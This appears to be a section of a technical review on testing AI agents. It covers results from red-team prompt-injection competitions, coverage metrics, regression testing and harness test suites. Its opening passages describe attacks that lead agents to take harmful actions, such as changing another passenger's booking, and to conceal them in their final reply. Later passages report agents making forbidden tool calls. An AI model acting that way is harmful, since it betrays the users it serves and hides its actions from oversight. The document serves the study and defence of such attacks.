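The two largest sources of evidence from human red teams are public competitions on a platform run by Gray Swan AI, a security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one that allowed only indirect attacks.

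| | 2025 competition | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attack route | Direct messages and injected material | Injected material only |
| Success | The agent violates its stated policy | Usually a harmful action and a final reply that conceals it |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
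| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

In 2025, red-team participants made every model violate its policy in every type of scenario. Attacks using injected material succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks using direct messages.

In the later competition, participants controlled one piece of external data, such as an email or a file. They saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Neither competition included the newest models, so the rates are more useful for understanding the method than for choosing a model.

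Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer building a regression suite will therefore learn more from attacks that have worked on a resistant model.

Many attacks also failed when the group repeated them on the same model where they had first succeeded. Such failures are likely because results vary from run to run, so a tester has to repeat an attack to find out how reliably it works.

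### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Attackers can usually try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds follows the pass@k formula, where *p* is now the attacker's chance of success on each attempt.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | 99.99% |

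Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per conversation of making the airline agent change another passenger's seat. An airline that blocks the attacker after ten conversations keeps the total risk below 10%, while one that allows 100 has a risk of 63%. The limit is much less effective if the attacker can open new accounts or practise on a copy of the agent.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can predict too much or too little success. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than it predicts. If some scenarios are much harder than others, an average rate overstates the chance of success in the hard ones. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 per scenario if spread evenly. With a uniform 0.5% chance per attempt, they should have succeeded in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Uneven effort may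 explain part of the gap, but the successes probably clustered in the scenarios where the model was weakest.

In the benchmark built from the 2025 competition, a single query caused a policy violation in 20–60% of scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, ten queries caused violations in nearly all scenarios. These rates are much higher than the competition's 3.4% per attempt because the benchmark draws on 4,700 attacks that had already succeeded. The single-query rate therefore represents an attacker who starts with a collection of tested attacks.

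### Why contest rates don't compare

The 2025 competition's published success rate of 12.7% is per user session, and each session could include several attempts. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%. In the 2026 competition, participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The rates per attempt are almost the same in both years, but comparing 12.7% with 3.2% would suggest that agents had become four times as resistant. The similar rates per attempt don't show a lack of progress either, because the models, scenarios and rules all changed.

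The definition of success matters just as much. Participants got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these also met the criteria for the final reply, such as concealing the attack. The published rates imply that Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and that a quarter of those met the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore looks 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5 under the full definition, but only about eight times as vulnerable if the harmful action alone counts.

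Success rates also depend on what participants know and how they spend their time. In the later competition, they could choose their targets and reuse attacks that worked, and the organisers removed only exact duplicates. One participant's template, with small changes, accounts for 63 of the curated successes, across 21 scenarios and nine models. Reusing a template raises the success rate without revealing a new weakness. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because real attackers would rarely know so much about the conversation. The bound doesn't cover attacks that span several turns, which the rules didn't allow.

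None of these figures is a failure rate in normal use, because every attempt in a contest is hostile. If one airline conversation in 10,000 contained an attack, and 3% of attacks succeeded, attacks would cause three failures per million conversations. A contest doesn't measure how common attacks are in normal use, and its success rate applies only to its own participants and rules. It also doesn't measure ordinary errors, such as recording seat 12D when the customer asked for 12C.

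## What a test suite has exercised: coverage measures for agents

An attack success rate leaves open how much of an agent the attacks reached, since thousands of attempts may all go through the same tool. Coverage measures fill this gap. For a list of items *O* and a set of tests *X*,

Cov(*X*) = (items in *O* that at least one test in *X* exercises) / (items in *O*).

For ordinary software, the items are usually the program's statements or its branches, which are the alternatives at each decision in the code. Testers of agents can't list everything a customer might type, so they must choose something else to list, and that choice determines what a high score means.

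### One branch, many behaviours

Branch coverage reveals little about the airline agent because the model makes most of the decisions. The same lines of code run if the model passes the update tool seat 12D instead of 12C, or another passenger's confirmation number. A single seat change covers this branch, so further seat changes don't raise the score, whether they are correct or not.

Branch coverage is still useful for the ordinary code. It would show, for instance, that no test had made the flight-number check fail.

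### Tools, paths, states, boundaries and models

*AgentAssay* replaces the list of branches with five measures. The last column applies them to an invented set of tests for the airline agent.

| Measure | Formula | Airline tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tools called / tools available | 2/2 = 100% |
| Path | Distinct sequences of actions and tools seen / estimated number of possible sequences | 12/18 = 67% |
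| State | 1 − e^(−*s*/λ), with *s* distinct states reached and λ expected | *s* = λ, so 63% |
| Boundary | Extreme argument values tried / extreme values listed | 2/4 = 50% |
| Model | Models tested / models the agent should support | 1/1 = 100% |

Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so *AgentAssay* estimates the total with a formula ecologists use for unseen species. If the tests produce *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ appear once and *f*₂ appear twice, the estimated total is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). With 12 paths, six seen once and three seen twice, the estimate is 12 + 36/6 = 18, so coverage is 12/18, or 67%. If the next run follows a new path, the estimate rises to 13 + 49/6, or about 21, and coverage falls to 61%. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that finding a new path can lower the score. Paths omit each call's arguments, so requests for seat 12C and the non-existent seat 99Z count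 as the same path.

A state combines the agent's position in the workflow, its stored variables and a fingerprint of the recent conversation. The tester groups states into broader classes. The measure also depends on λ, which the tester has to estimate from earlier tests. Boundary coverage concerns the ends of each argument's range. A suite could try the first and last seats on the plane without ever trying an out-of-range seat such as 99Z.

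The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, 73% here, and it is zero if any of them is zero. An airline that supports only one model automatically scores 100% on model coverage. Leaving that measure out would lower the overall score to 68%.

### The airline program's 13 obligations

Tool coverage does not record which agent made a call. If the triage agent called the lookup tool against the rules, the call would still count. Kahani and Bagherzadeh avoid this by listing the links between agents and tools. Their extractor reads the program's code and produces a list of "obligations", each of which at least one test should exercise. The airline program has 13:

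- three agents;
- two permitted tool links, between the question-answering agent and the lookup tool and between the seat-booking agent and the update tool;
- four forbidden tool links, between the triage agent and either tool and between each specialist and the other's tool;
- four handovers, from triage to each specialist and back.

For each obligation, a language model writes a customer message that should exercise it without naming the agent or tool. The harness runs the message with simulated tools and checks the trajectory for the expected call or handover. If the call or handover is missing, the language model uses a record of what happened to write another message, for up to five attempts in total. Kahani and Bagherzadeh used gpt-4.1-mini to write the messages and run the agents, in ten workflows built with the Agents SDK or in its style.

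| Obligation | Airline program | Ten workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3 of 3 | 49 listed, no separate result |
| Permitted tool links exercised | 2 of 2 | 45 of 65 |
| Forbidden calls provoked | 0 of 4 | 23 of 248 |
| Handovers exercised | 4 of 4 | 31 of 41 |
| Total listed | 13 | 403 |

The three agents in the airline column follow from the handovers, since exercising all four reaches every agent.

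The paper's summary gives different results for two rows of the table, 54 of 75 permitted links and 36 of 48 handovers. With those totals, the four categories would add up to 420 obligations, not the stated 403. The table instead uses the results for the individual workflows, which do add up to 403 (49 + 65 + 248 + 41). The percentages hardly differ. Permitted links are at 72% in the summary and 69% in the table, and handovers are at 75% and 76%.

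Eleven of the 20 missed permitted links were in one investment workflow. Many involved handover-like objects that the extractor had listed as tools but the harness could not call. These lower the score however good the tests are. Without this workflow, the score would be 32 of 41, or 78%. Most of the other misses involved agents two handovers away from the start, or specialists whose roles overlapped.

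Rewriting a message until it works can also hide a fault. In one workflow, an assistant should hand the conversation to a Spanish-speaking agent when the user prefers Spanish. In the third attempt, the user said they were more comfortable in Spanish and asked for an explanation in it, but the assistant answered in Spanish itself. In the fourth, the user asked to be connected to "someone who can assist in Spanish", and the assistant handed over the conversation. The coverage score counts the handover as exercised, but a tester checking correctness would also record the third attempt as an apparent failure.

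### When good behaviour leaves an item uncovered

If a test ends without a forbidden call, the agent may have avoided making one or never had a reason to. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's definition therefore requires explicit evidence, such as a refusal, a block by the harness or an attempted call. In their experiments, however, only an attempted call counted. As a result, an airline agent that makes no forbidden calls can exercise at most nine of its 13 obligations, and an agent would have to break every tool restriction to exercise all 13.

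The airline score of 0 of 4 also omits the triage agent's stray call to the lookup tool, because the published count includes a call only if it occurs in the test written for that forbidden link. The stray call occurred in a test written for a different one. The general formula lets any test cover any item, so the stray call would raise the score to 1 of 4.

It would be clearer to report separately how many forbidden links the tester probed and how many of those the agent violated, along with the number of attempts per link. The number of attempts matters because five can miss a violation. An agent with a 20% chance of making the forbidden call on each independent attempt would make no such call in five attempts 33% of the time.

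The list of forbidden links is partly an artefact of the extraction. The method's definition leaves out any pair of agent and tool that the program doesn't mention, but in all ten workflows the permitted and forbidden links add up to the number of agents times the number of tools. The extraction evidently turned every missing permission into a prohibition, so the number of prohibitions grows quickly with the size of the workflow. One workflow with 12 agents and 12 tools supplied 132 of the 248 prohibitions but only six of the 23 violations.

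The forbidden tools in these tests are stand-ins, so a violation shows what the model might do if a configuration mistake exposed the tool. A developer would still want to know this, but it doesn't show that the program as written makes a forbidden call.

### Written instructions as the list

Tan, Huang and Sun (*Skill Coverage*, 2026) take the items to be covered from a skill, a reusable document of instructions that an agent reads for a certain kind of task. They rewrite each testable instruction as "When (condition), the agent shall (behaviour)". A run covers the instruction if the condition arises, and a separate verdict records whether the agent complied.

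For the airline, one item might be "When a customer asks for a new seat, the agent shall ask for the confirmation number". A test covers this item only if the customer asks for a new seat. The agent then passes if it asks for the number and fails if it invents one. This form also removes the difficulty with prohibitions, because an agent that encounters the condition and obeys the rule has covered the item.

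Tan and colleagues applied the measure to SkillsBench, a benchmark with 87 tasks and 202 skill documents. A language model proposed a list of instructions from the documents and people corrected it, which left 4,283 instructions. Five combinations of model and agent software then attempted every task three times. On average, each combination covered only 39% to 46% of the instructions.

A language model labeled which instructions each run had covered. On 359 sampled cases, it agreed with human annotators 89% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 98% of the time. The model's 11% disagreement rate is larger than the seven-point gap between the highest and lowest combinations, so the measure can't reliably rank them. Developers can still use it to find instructions that no test has triggered.

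### Coverage inside the model

The measures so far use only what an outside observer can see. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, instead measure how widely a set of harmful prompts spreads across a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading text. They start with 100 harmful prompts and record these numbers in the model's middle layers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which the recorded numbers vary most. For a new prompt *x*, the activation along direction *v*_j is

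*f*_j(*x*) = *v*_j · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*₀),

where *h*(*x*) is the model's internal representation of the prompt and *μ*₀ is the average over the original 100. Six measures use these activations.

| Measure | Items in the list | A prompt covers an item if |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature | 64 directions | Its activation exceeds a threshold |
| Top-*k* feature | 64 directions | The direction is among its two strongest |
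| Feature intensity | 640 ranges, ten per direction | Its activation is within the range |
| Semantic cluster | 32 clusters of the original prompts | The cluster is its nearest |
| Pairwise concept | 2,016 pairs of directions | Both activations exceed a threshold |
| Cluster boundary | 32 clusters | The cluster is its nearest but still far away |

The pairwise measure applies the idea behind covering arrays to directions inside the model instead of settings chosen by the tester.

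The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent out models usually don't provide. Wei and colleagues tested it on three chat models with about seven billion parameters each. The models were several generations old and had no tools. The measures might show whether a collection of attack texts is varied, but not what an agent did after reading one.

### From coverage to a release decision

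*AgentAssay* combines coverage with a test for regressions, cases where a new version performs worse than the old one. The procedure repeats each task and computes a confidence interval for the success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the airline requires an 85% success rate. After 45 successes in 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. After 180 successes in 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes.

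To compare two versions, the procedure gives a fail only if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum, δ. It gives a pass if the drop is not significant and the test had enough runs to detect a drop of δ. Anything else is inconclusive. The number of runs for each version is

*n* = (*z*_1−α + *z*_1−β)² × [*p*_b(1 − *p*_b) + *p*_c(1 − *p*_c)] / δ²,

where *p*_b and *p*_c are the old and new success rates. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 215 runs per version, for a 5% risk of a false alarm and a supposed 90% chance of detection.

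The real chance of detecting a true drop of exactly ten points is about 50%, because the observed drop is smaller than ten points about half the time, and the procedure then does not give a fail verdict. A tester can restore the 90% chance by planning for a ten-point drop but giving a fail verdict for any significant observed drop of five points or more.

*AgentAssay* also includes a sequential test, which can stop early. To choose between a 90% and an 80% success rate, it keeps a running score that falls by 0.118 after each success and rises by 0.693 after each failure. The agent passes if the score reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89. The test takes about 54 runs on average whichever rate is true, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test. A worked example in *AgentAssay* gives 34 runs for an agent at 80%, but the paper's formula gives 54. The sequential test treats the 90% as known,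 so it doesn't allow for uncertainty in the old version's measured rate.

A deployment gate then releases the new version if every task passes and overall coverage is above a minimum, and blocks it if any task fails. Otherwise, a person decides.

The published experiments don't show this procedure catching a regression, because the success rate stayed at 100% throughout. For the same reason, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time, 78% fewer than the 100 runs it was compared with. The test would usually need more runs for an agent that sometimes failed.

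*AgentAssay* reports a detection rate of 86% for another test, which compares "fingerprints" of 14 numbers per run, such as tool use, length and cost. It reports a rate of zero for ordinary pass-or-fail testing. But the paper describes no deliberate change to the agents in this experiment, and says experiments with planted regressions are still in preparation. Some or all of the 86% may therefore be false alarms.

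### Does higher coverage find more faults?

*AgentAssay* proposes that a test suite scoring higher on all five of the paper's measures should find, on average, at least as many faults as a lower-scoring one. A suite that uses both airline tools and tries every valid extreme would outscore a single request for seat 99Z, yet only the single request exposes the missing seat check. Such an exception doesn't disprove an average tendency, but it shows why the proposal needs evidence. *AgentAssay* cites an experiment as validation, but that experiment reports token use, cost and response times and doesn't count faults.

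Kahani and Bagherzadeh's study can't answer the question either. They ran each evaluation once, didn't compare suites with different coverage, and left tests with planted faults for future work. They did find 23 forbidden calls, but their score counts a forbidden link as exercised only when the agent makes the forbidden call, so the coverage count and the fault count for these links are the same.

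Tan and colleagues found that runs that completed their task covered about ten percentage points more of the instructions than runs that failed, with gaps of 5 to 17 points across the five combinations. This correlation doesn't show that coverage finds faults. Success probably raises coverage, because a run that gets further meets more conditions. Testers looking for faults also need runs that fail, and in these data the failed runs had lower coverage. Combinations that completed more tasks did not tend to have higher coverage. For example, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 53% of tasks and covered 39% of the instructions, while OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 33% and covered 44%.

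They also emphasised the instructions that agents had violated in failed tasks and ran those tasks again. On average, 16% of the new attempts succeeded. But they compared these attempts with the original failures, not with fresh runs of the unchanged skill. If the agents' success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, a third of the tasks that failed once would succeed on the next run with no change. Run-to-run variability could therefore account for the entire 16%.

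*RACC* reports a controlled comparison, though not on agents. Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful prompts and added the same number of prompts from one of four categories. The table gives the average rise in coverage on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests, for *RACC*'s six measures and for five older measures that count activity in individual neurons.

| Prompts added | Rise in *RACC* coverage | Rise in neuron coverage |
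|---|---|---|
| Other harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| Paraphrases of existing prompts | 1.7% | 7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Attacks already known to succeed | 7.7% | 9.6% |

The neuron measures rose most for harmless prompts, so a tester who maximised them would collect prompts that are useless in a safety test. *RACC* filtered out harmless prompts and paraphrases well. It separated successful attacks from other harmful prompts much less clearly (7.7% against 5.8%), and for one of the three models some of its measures rose more with the ordinary prompts. The comparison shows that *RACC* scores respond to the right kind of material. Wei and colleagues also use the scores to order tests and select attack prompts, which is closer to finding faults, but those faults are harmful replies from a chat model.

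The best controlled evidence on agents comes from *VeriGrey*, which achieved more of the attacker's goals on the same budget when it kept inputs that produced new tool-call sequences. This supports using new behaviour to guide a search, but it doesn't show that a finished suite with 80% path coverage finds more faults than one with 60%. To test that, researchers would have to plant the same faults in copies of an agent and compare suites with different coverage but the same number of runs.

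### What perturbation suites and adversarial searches would cover

None of these four studies measures the coverage of a perturbation suite or an adversarial search on agents, but the airline program is small enough to work through by hand. The table assumes that the agents route requests correctly and that a specialist returns to triage only when the customer changes the subject.

| Tests | Agents | Permitted links | Forbidden links | Handovers | Total |
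|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary seat change | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 13 |
| Twenty rewordings of it, ten runs each | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 13 |
| The same request with faults in the update tool | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 13 |
| A search that changes another passenger's booking | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 13 |
| One seat change interrupted by a baggage question | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 of 13 |

The 200 reworded runs could reveal a brittle routing decision, but their coverage is no higher than that of one ordinary run. The search finds the most serious failure in the table but adds no coverage, because the seat-booking agent makes the harmful change through a tool it is allowed to use. The interrupted conversation covers everything a well-behaved agent can exercise, but it would miss both problems.

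Other measures would distinguish some of these tests. A fault that makes the agent retry creates a new path. Rewordings can raise state coverage even if the agent does the same thing each time, because the conversation is part of the state. An attack that makes the agent skip the question about the confirmation number would produce a fail verdict under *Skill Coverage*. But none of the measures lists the combinations of tool and fault that a tester has injected, and none weights its items by how much harm a failure would do or how often customers would encounter it.

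They also count an item as exercised after a single run. If the triage agent sends seat requests to the right specialist only 60% of the time, one successful run is enough to mark the handover as covered. A tester could instead report, for each obligation, how many runs should have exercised it and how many of those the agent handled correctly. For the airline program, 50 runs of the interrupted conversation would give up to 50 observations of each of the nine obligations, but only for that one wording.

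## Comparison with standard software testing

Coverage comes from standard software testing, which developers have refined over decades for the kind of code that makes up an agent's harness. Standard methods rely on a program behaving the same way every time, which an agent's model does not do. How much of standard testing still applies therefore depends on which part of the agent the developer is testing.

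### Unit, integration, regression and mutation testing

A *unit test* checks one small piece of a program by itself, such as the airline's seat-update tool. An *integration test* checks that pieces work together, such as whether the harness passes the model's two values to that tool in the right order. An *acceptance test* runs the whole system as a customer would use it. Developers usually write many unit tests and few acceptance tests, because unit tests run faster and show more clearly what is broken. A *regression test* is any test that developers rerun after a change to check that nothing has stopped working.

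*Mutation testing*, which produces the mutation score, plants small faults in the program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The score is stricter than coverage because a test can run a line without checking what the line did. For example, a test that calls the update tool and checks only for error messages would still pass if the tool stored the wrong seat. Some planted changes do not affect the program's behaviour, so tests usually cannot score 100%.

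### Four assumptions behind standard tests

Testers of standard software assume that they can specify what the program should do, that the same input gives the same result, that they know the right answer, and that similar inputs give similar results.

| Assumption | Harness and tools | Model's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A specification exists | Usually holds | Holds for some outcomes, such as the final seat, but many different conversations are acceptable |
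| Results repeat | Holds once the tester controls clocks, random numbers and outside services | Fails, often even at temperature zero |
| The right answer is known | Usually holds | Holds for bookings, but often fails for replies and plans |
| Similar inputs behave alike | Holds within classes that the tester can read from the code | Fails when a rewording changes the agent's action |

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares the second problem to flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged software. Developers of ordinary software treat flakiness as a defect in the test, but in an agent it may be the behaviour testers need to measure. Metamorphic testing helps with the third problem.

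*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument about the fourth assumption. It extracts 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions behind them. Testers divide inputs into classes that should behave alike, then try one or more from each class rather than every input, concentrating on the edges of each class. The range of possible behaviour can be infinite, as long as testers can divide it in this way.

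An agent's whole trajectory matters, and the number of possible trajectories multiplies at each step. An agent that chooses among four actions at each of eight steps can follow 65,536 sequences of actions, before counting different tool arguments. The agent also decides what to look up, so two similar requests can lead it to read different material and act differently.

In one invented scenario, an agent proposes two changes to an army's deployment. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other reassigns the unit protecting the main force an hour before that force is committed. A tester who classifies inputs by type of action would call both "unit reassignments" and might sample only the harmless one.

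Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods rather than from experiments. Liu and colleagues' experiment with equivalent tool definitions provides some direct evidence for them.

The review also questions when regression tests should run. Developers normally rerun them after a declared change, but an agent that remembers earlier sessions can behave differently without a new release. The small airline program has no such memory, but an unannounced update to a hosted model would have a similar effect.

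Developers can restore some of the assumptions of standard testing by moving a decision from the model into code. If the update tool rejected seats that don't exist, a unit test could try all 120 valid seats and some invalid ones, and the results would hold whatever the model did beforehand. Richard and colleagues propose running such checks before high-consequence actions.

### Replacing the model with prepared replies

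Developers can also make the harness testable by replacing the model with a stand-in that has the same interface and returns replies the tester wrote in advance. The harness processes these replies as usual and logs every tool call, and the test compares the log with the expected calls. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) describe how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services use this method.

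The tester can also combine prepared and real replies. In one test of a driver-assistance agent, prepared replies are used for a greeting and a vehicle check, and the real model starts replying when the driver asks for winter tyres next Monday. The test passes if the agent lists the available appointments and books a particular one with the right reason.

The prepared opening removes one source of variation, but the real model's part of the run still varies. Suppose a release has to pass 20 such tests and an agent passes each one 95% of the time, independently. At least one test would fail in 64% of attempts, even if the developer had changed nothing. Developers therefore need to run each test repeatedly and set a required success rate, as in *AgentAssay*.

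A test that uses only prepared replies instead of a real model gives the same result every time, runs almost instantly and costs nothing in model fees. But it checks only how the harness handles replies that the tester thought of, and it will keep passing even if the real model starts writing its tool calls differently. Kohl and colleagues also warn that an integration test that replaces every component with a stand-in reveals little about how the real components work together. They report easier diagnosis and faster testing, but acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative and that they did not compare their results with development without these tests.

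### How thoroughly do developers test agent harnesses?

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge et al., 2026) measured the existing test suites of ten widely used open-source agents, with particular attention to code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool call or decides whether to retry. To find this code, an analysis program traced the output of each model call through the rest of the agent's code. On average, the model-dependent code contained 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, so it has more decision points per line than the rest.

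| Agent | Model-dependent lines covered | Model-dependent branches covered | Mutation score | Lines covered in whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 83.1% | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| Roo Code | 68.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% | 57.3% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 50.6% | 53.2% | 59.7% |
| OpenHands | 54.9% | 53.4% | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Aider | 53.9% | 48.9% | 35.1% | 58.7% |
| SWE-agent | 44.8% | 44.2% | 24.1% | 58.5% |
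| Browser Use | 28.3% | 25.5% | 25.2% | 37.5% |
| PR-Agent | 27.1% | 25.8% | 16.9% | 37.9% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.7% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 25.8% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 20.8% |
| Average | 44.3% | 41.2% | 33.6% | 49.5% |

The mutation scores apply only to the model-dependent code. About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but no test failed. The tests therefore detected only a little over half of the faults in the code they ran.

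On average, test coverage of model-dependent code is close to that of the whole project, although Xiong and colleagues emphasise how little attention developers give this code. Its line coverage is lower (44% against 49%), but its branch coverage is higher (41% against 37%). The larger problem is that most of these projects test too little of their code overall. Coverage also varies widely, from 5% of model-dependent lines in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code.

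The group then examined a sample of 700 decisions in the model-dependent code. Existing tests exercised every outcome for 26% of these decisions and no outcome for 50%. They exercised every outcome for 38% of the decisions that handle tool calls, but for only 18% of those for error recovery and 14% of those for agent coordination. Fault injection therefore exercises code that developers' own tests often miss.

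All ten projects use stand-ins for the model, so that alone doesn't explain Kimi Code's high scores. The group attributes them to scripted sequences of replies, local servers that imitate outside services, and reusable helpers that build valid model replies. OpenClaw's tests build this material separately for each case, which makes it harder to reach code deep in the harness. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the tests of only two projects.

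### Generated tests and 122 harness bugs

To fill these gaps, the group built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests.

1. The program finds model-dependent code that no existing test covers.
2. It asks the language model for a test, with instructions to respect the harness's "contracts". For example, a simulated tool call must have all the fields that a real one would have, and the test must first create any state that the code expects.
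3. The language model can request the definition of any function or data structure it needs.
4. The program repeats the process for other uncovered code, refining the tests as it goes.

With GPT-5 mini and two hours per project, the generated tests raised coverage of model-dependent lines by an average of 25.8 percentage points. Without contract support, the gain was about 13 points. The effect on large projects was sometimes tiny. In OpenClaw, for example, the new tests detected 185 more of the 46,967 planted faults, raising the mutation score by 0.39 points.

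The group also tried the method on 250 real bugs that developers had already fixed, choosing only bugs that the projects' tests at the time could not expose. HarnessTester detected 43 of them, compared with 15 without the contract support and two with the best existing test generators. It missed 83% of the bugs even though the task was easier than ordinary bug hunting. The group gave each method the names of the functions or classes that contained the bug. They could also run each test on the fixed version to filter out many false alarms, which isn't possible for a bug that nobody has found yet.

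The group generated tests for 100 functions per codebase in the latest versions of the agents and inspected every failure by hand. They found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Eleven of the new bugs were in Roo Code, whose archived repository no longer accepts reports. Developers have confirmed 69 of the other 77, or 90%. Generating the tests cost $81.64, or about 67 cents per bug, excluding the labour of inspecting failures.

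One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The harness is supposed to mask passwords and similar secrets before it saves a record of the run. The masking code handled a secret in a list but missed one in a list inside another list. The generated test put a fake secret in a nested list, saved the record and found the secret unmasked in the file. This test runs without a model, fails every time until someone fixes the bug, and points directly to the faulty code. A tester running the whole agent would first have to get the model to produce a nested list containing a secret.

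### What the tests in 157 projects are for

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) recorded the kinds of tests that developers wrote for 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub.

| Kind of test found in the repository | Projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
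| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-style tests | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or similar adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) |

The categories overlap, and a project counts if it has even one test of that kind. This helps explain why the 60.5% figure is so much higher than the roughly 7–8% that Huo and colleagues cite as the share of tests in open-source agent projects that concern security, performance, resilience and similar requirements.

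A project can have tests for a risk without testing that risk well. Dai and colleagues note that Browser Use has tests for removing sensitive values from action results, but the leak that Xiong and colleagues found was in the saved record, which is a different route to the same data. According to the survey, 152 of the 157 projects have several routes to similar powers, and a safeguard on one route may not protect another.

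### When the code passes its tests but is still unsafe

A suite can also run the right code and still miss a fault because its oracle checks the wrong property. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in code that agents write, rather than in the agents' own harnesses. The researchers gave security-related programming tasks to seven agent programs, all using GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 valid runs. Automated security checks flagged suspicious code that had passed the functional checks, and the researchers reviewed it by hand.

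In 170 confirmed "silent failures", the code passed the functional checks but was insecure. In 48% of these cases the agent left out a necessary protection, in 31% it introduced a new vulnerability, and in 21% its protection was inadequate. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that built a system command from text a user typed. It limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The code still passed the tests because they used only harmless text.

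The 170 cases are 16.5% of all runs, including runs that failed the functional checks, so the share among passing runs would be higher. The count also omits any vulnerability that the automated security checks missed. However, the model is old, and newer models may write safer code. The airline agent's tests could have a similar gap. A test that checks only for seat 12C in the final record would pass even if the agent had read out another passenger's details in the process.

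### Choosing which tests to rerun

Acceptance tests with a real model are expensive, so developers may want to run only some of them after each change. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing tasks without first running the agent, using published results from ten benchmarks with 12 to 101 agents each. It scored each strategy on how closely the agent's success rate on the chosen tasks matched its rate on the full benchmark, and on how many failures those tasks revealed.

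No strategy was best at both. The following results are medians over 13 agents for 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Category Partition groups tasks by features such as their source and length, then takes one from each group in turn. The difficulty strategy uses the tasks that a language model rates hardest on several factors.

| Selection | Error in success rate | Failures found | Cost of runs | Cost per failure |
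|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $45 | $1.64 |
| Category Partition | 1.8 points | 29 | $47 | $1.62 |
| Judged difficulty | 25.8 points | 53 | $80 | $1.51 |
| All 500 tasks | None | 136 | $225 | $1.65 |

Selecting tasks by judged difficulty found almost twice as many failures as selecting the same number at random. But hard tasks cost more to run, so the cost per failure was only 8% lower. The language model's difficulty ratings cost a further $8, which cancels the saving unless the developer reuses them for several agents. The main benefit is finding more failures in fewer runs, but the resulting success rate is very misleading.

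Judged difficulty found failures better than random selection on all ten benchmarks, so its advantage is well supported. The evidence for Category Partition is weaker. Category Partition estimated success rates better than random selection on seven of the ten benchmarks, and a method with no advantage would do at least that well about one time in six. The published statistical tests make the evidence look stronger because they treat 298 combinations of agent and benchmark as independent observations. But Category Partition chooses the same tasks for every agent on a benchmark, so one lucky choice improves the results for all of them.

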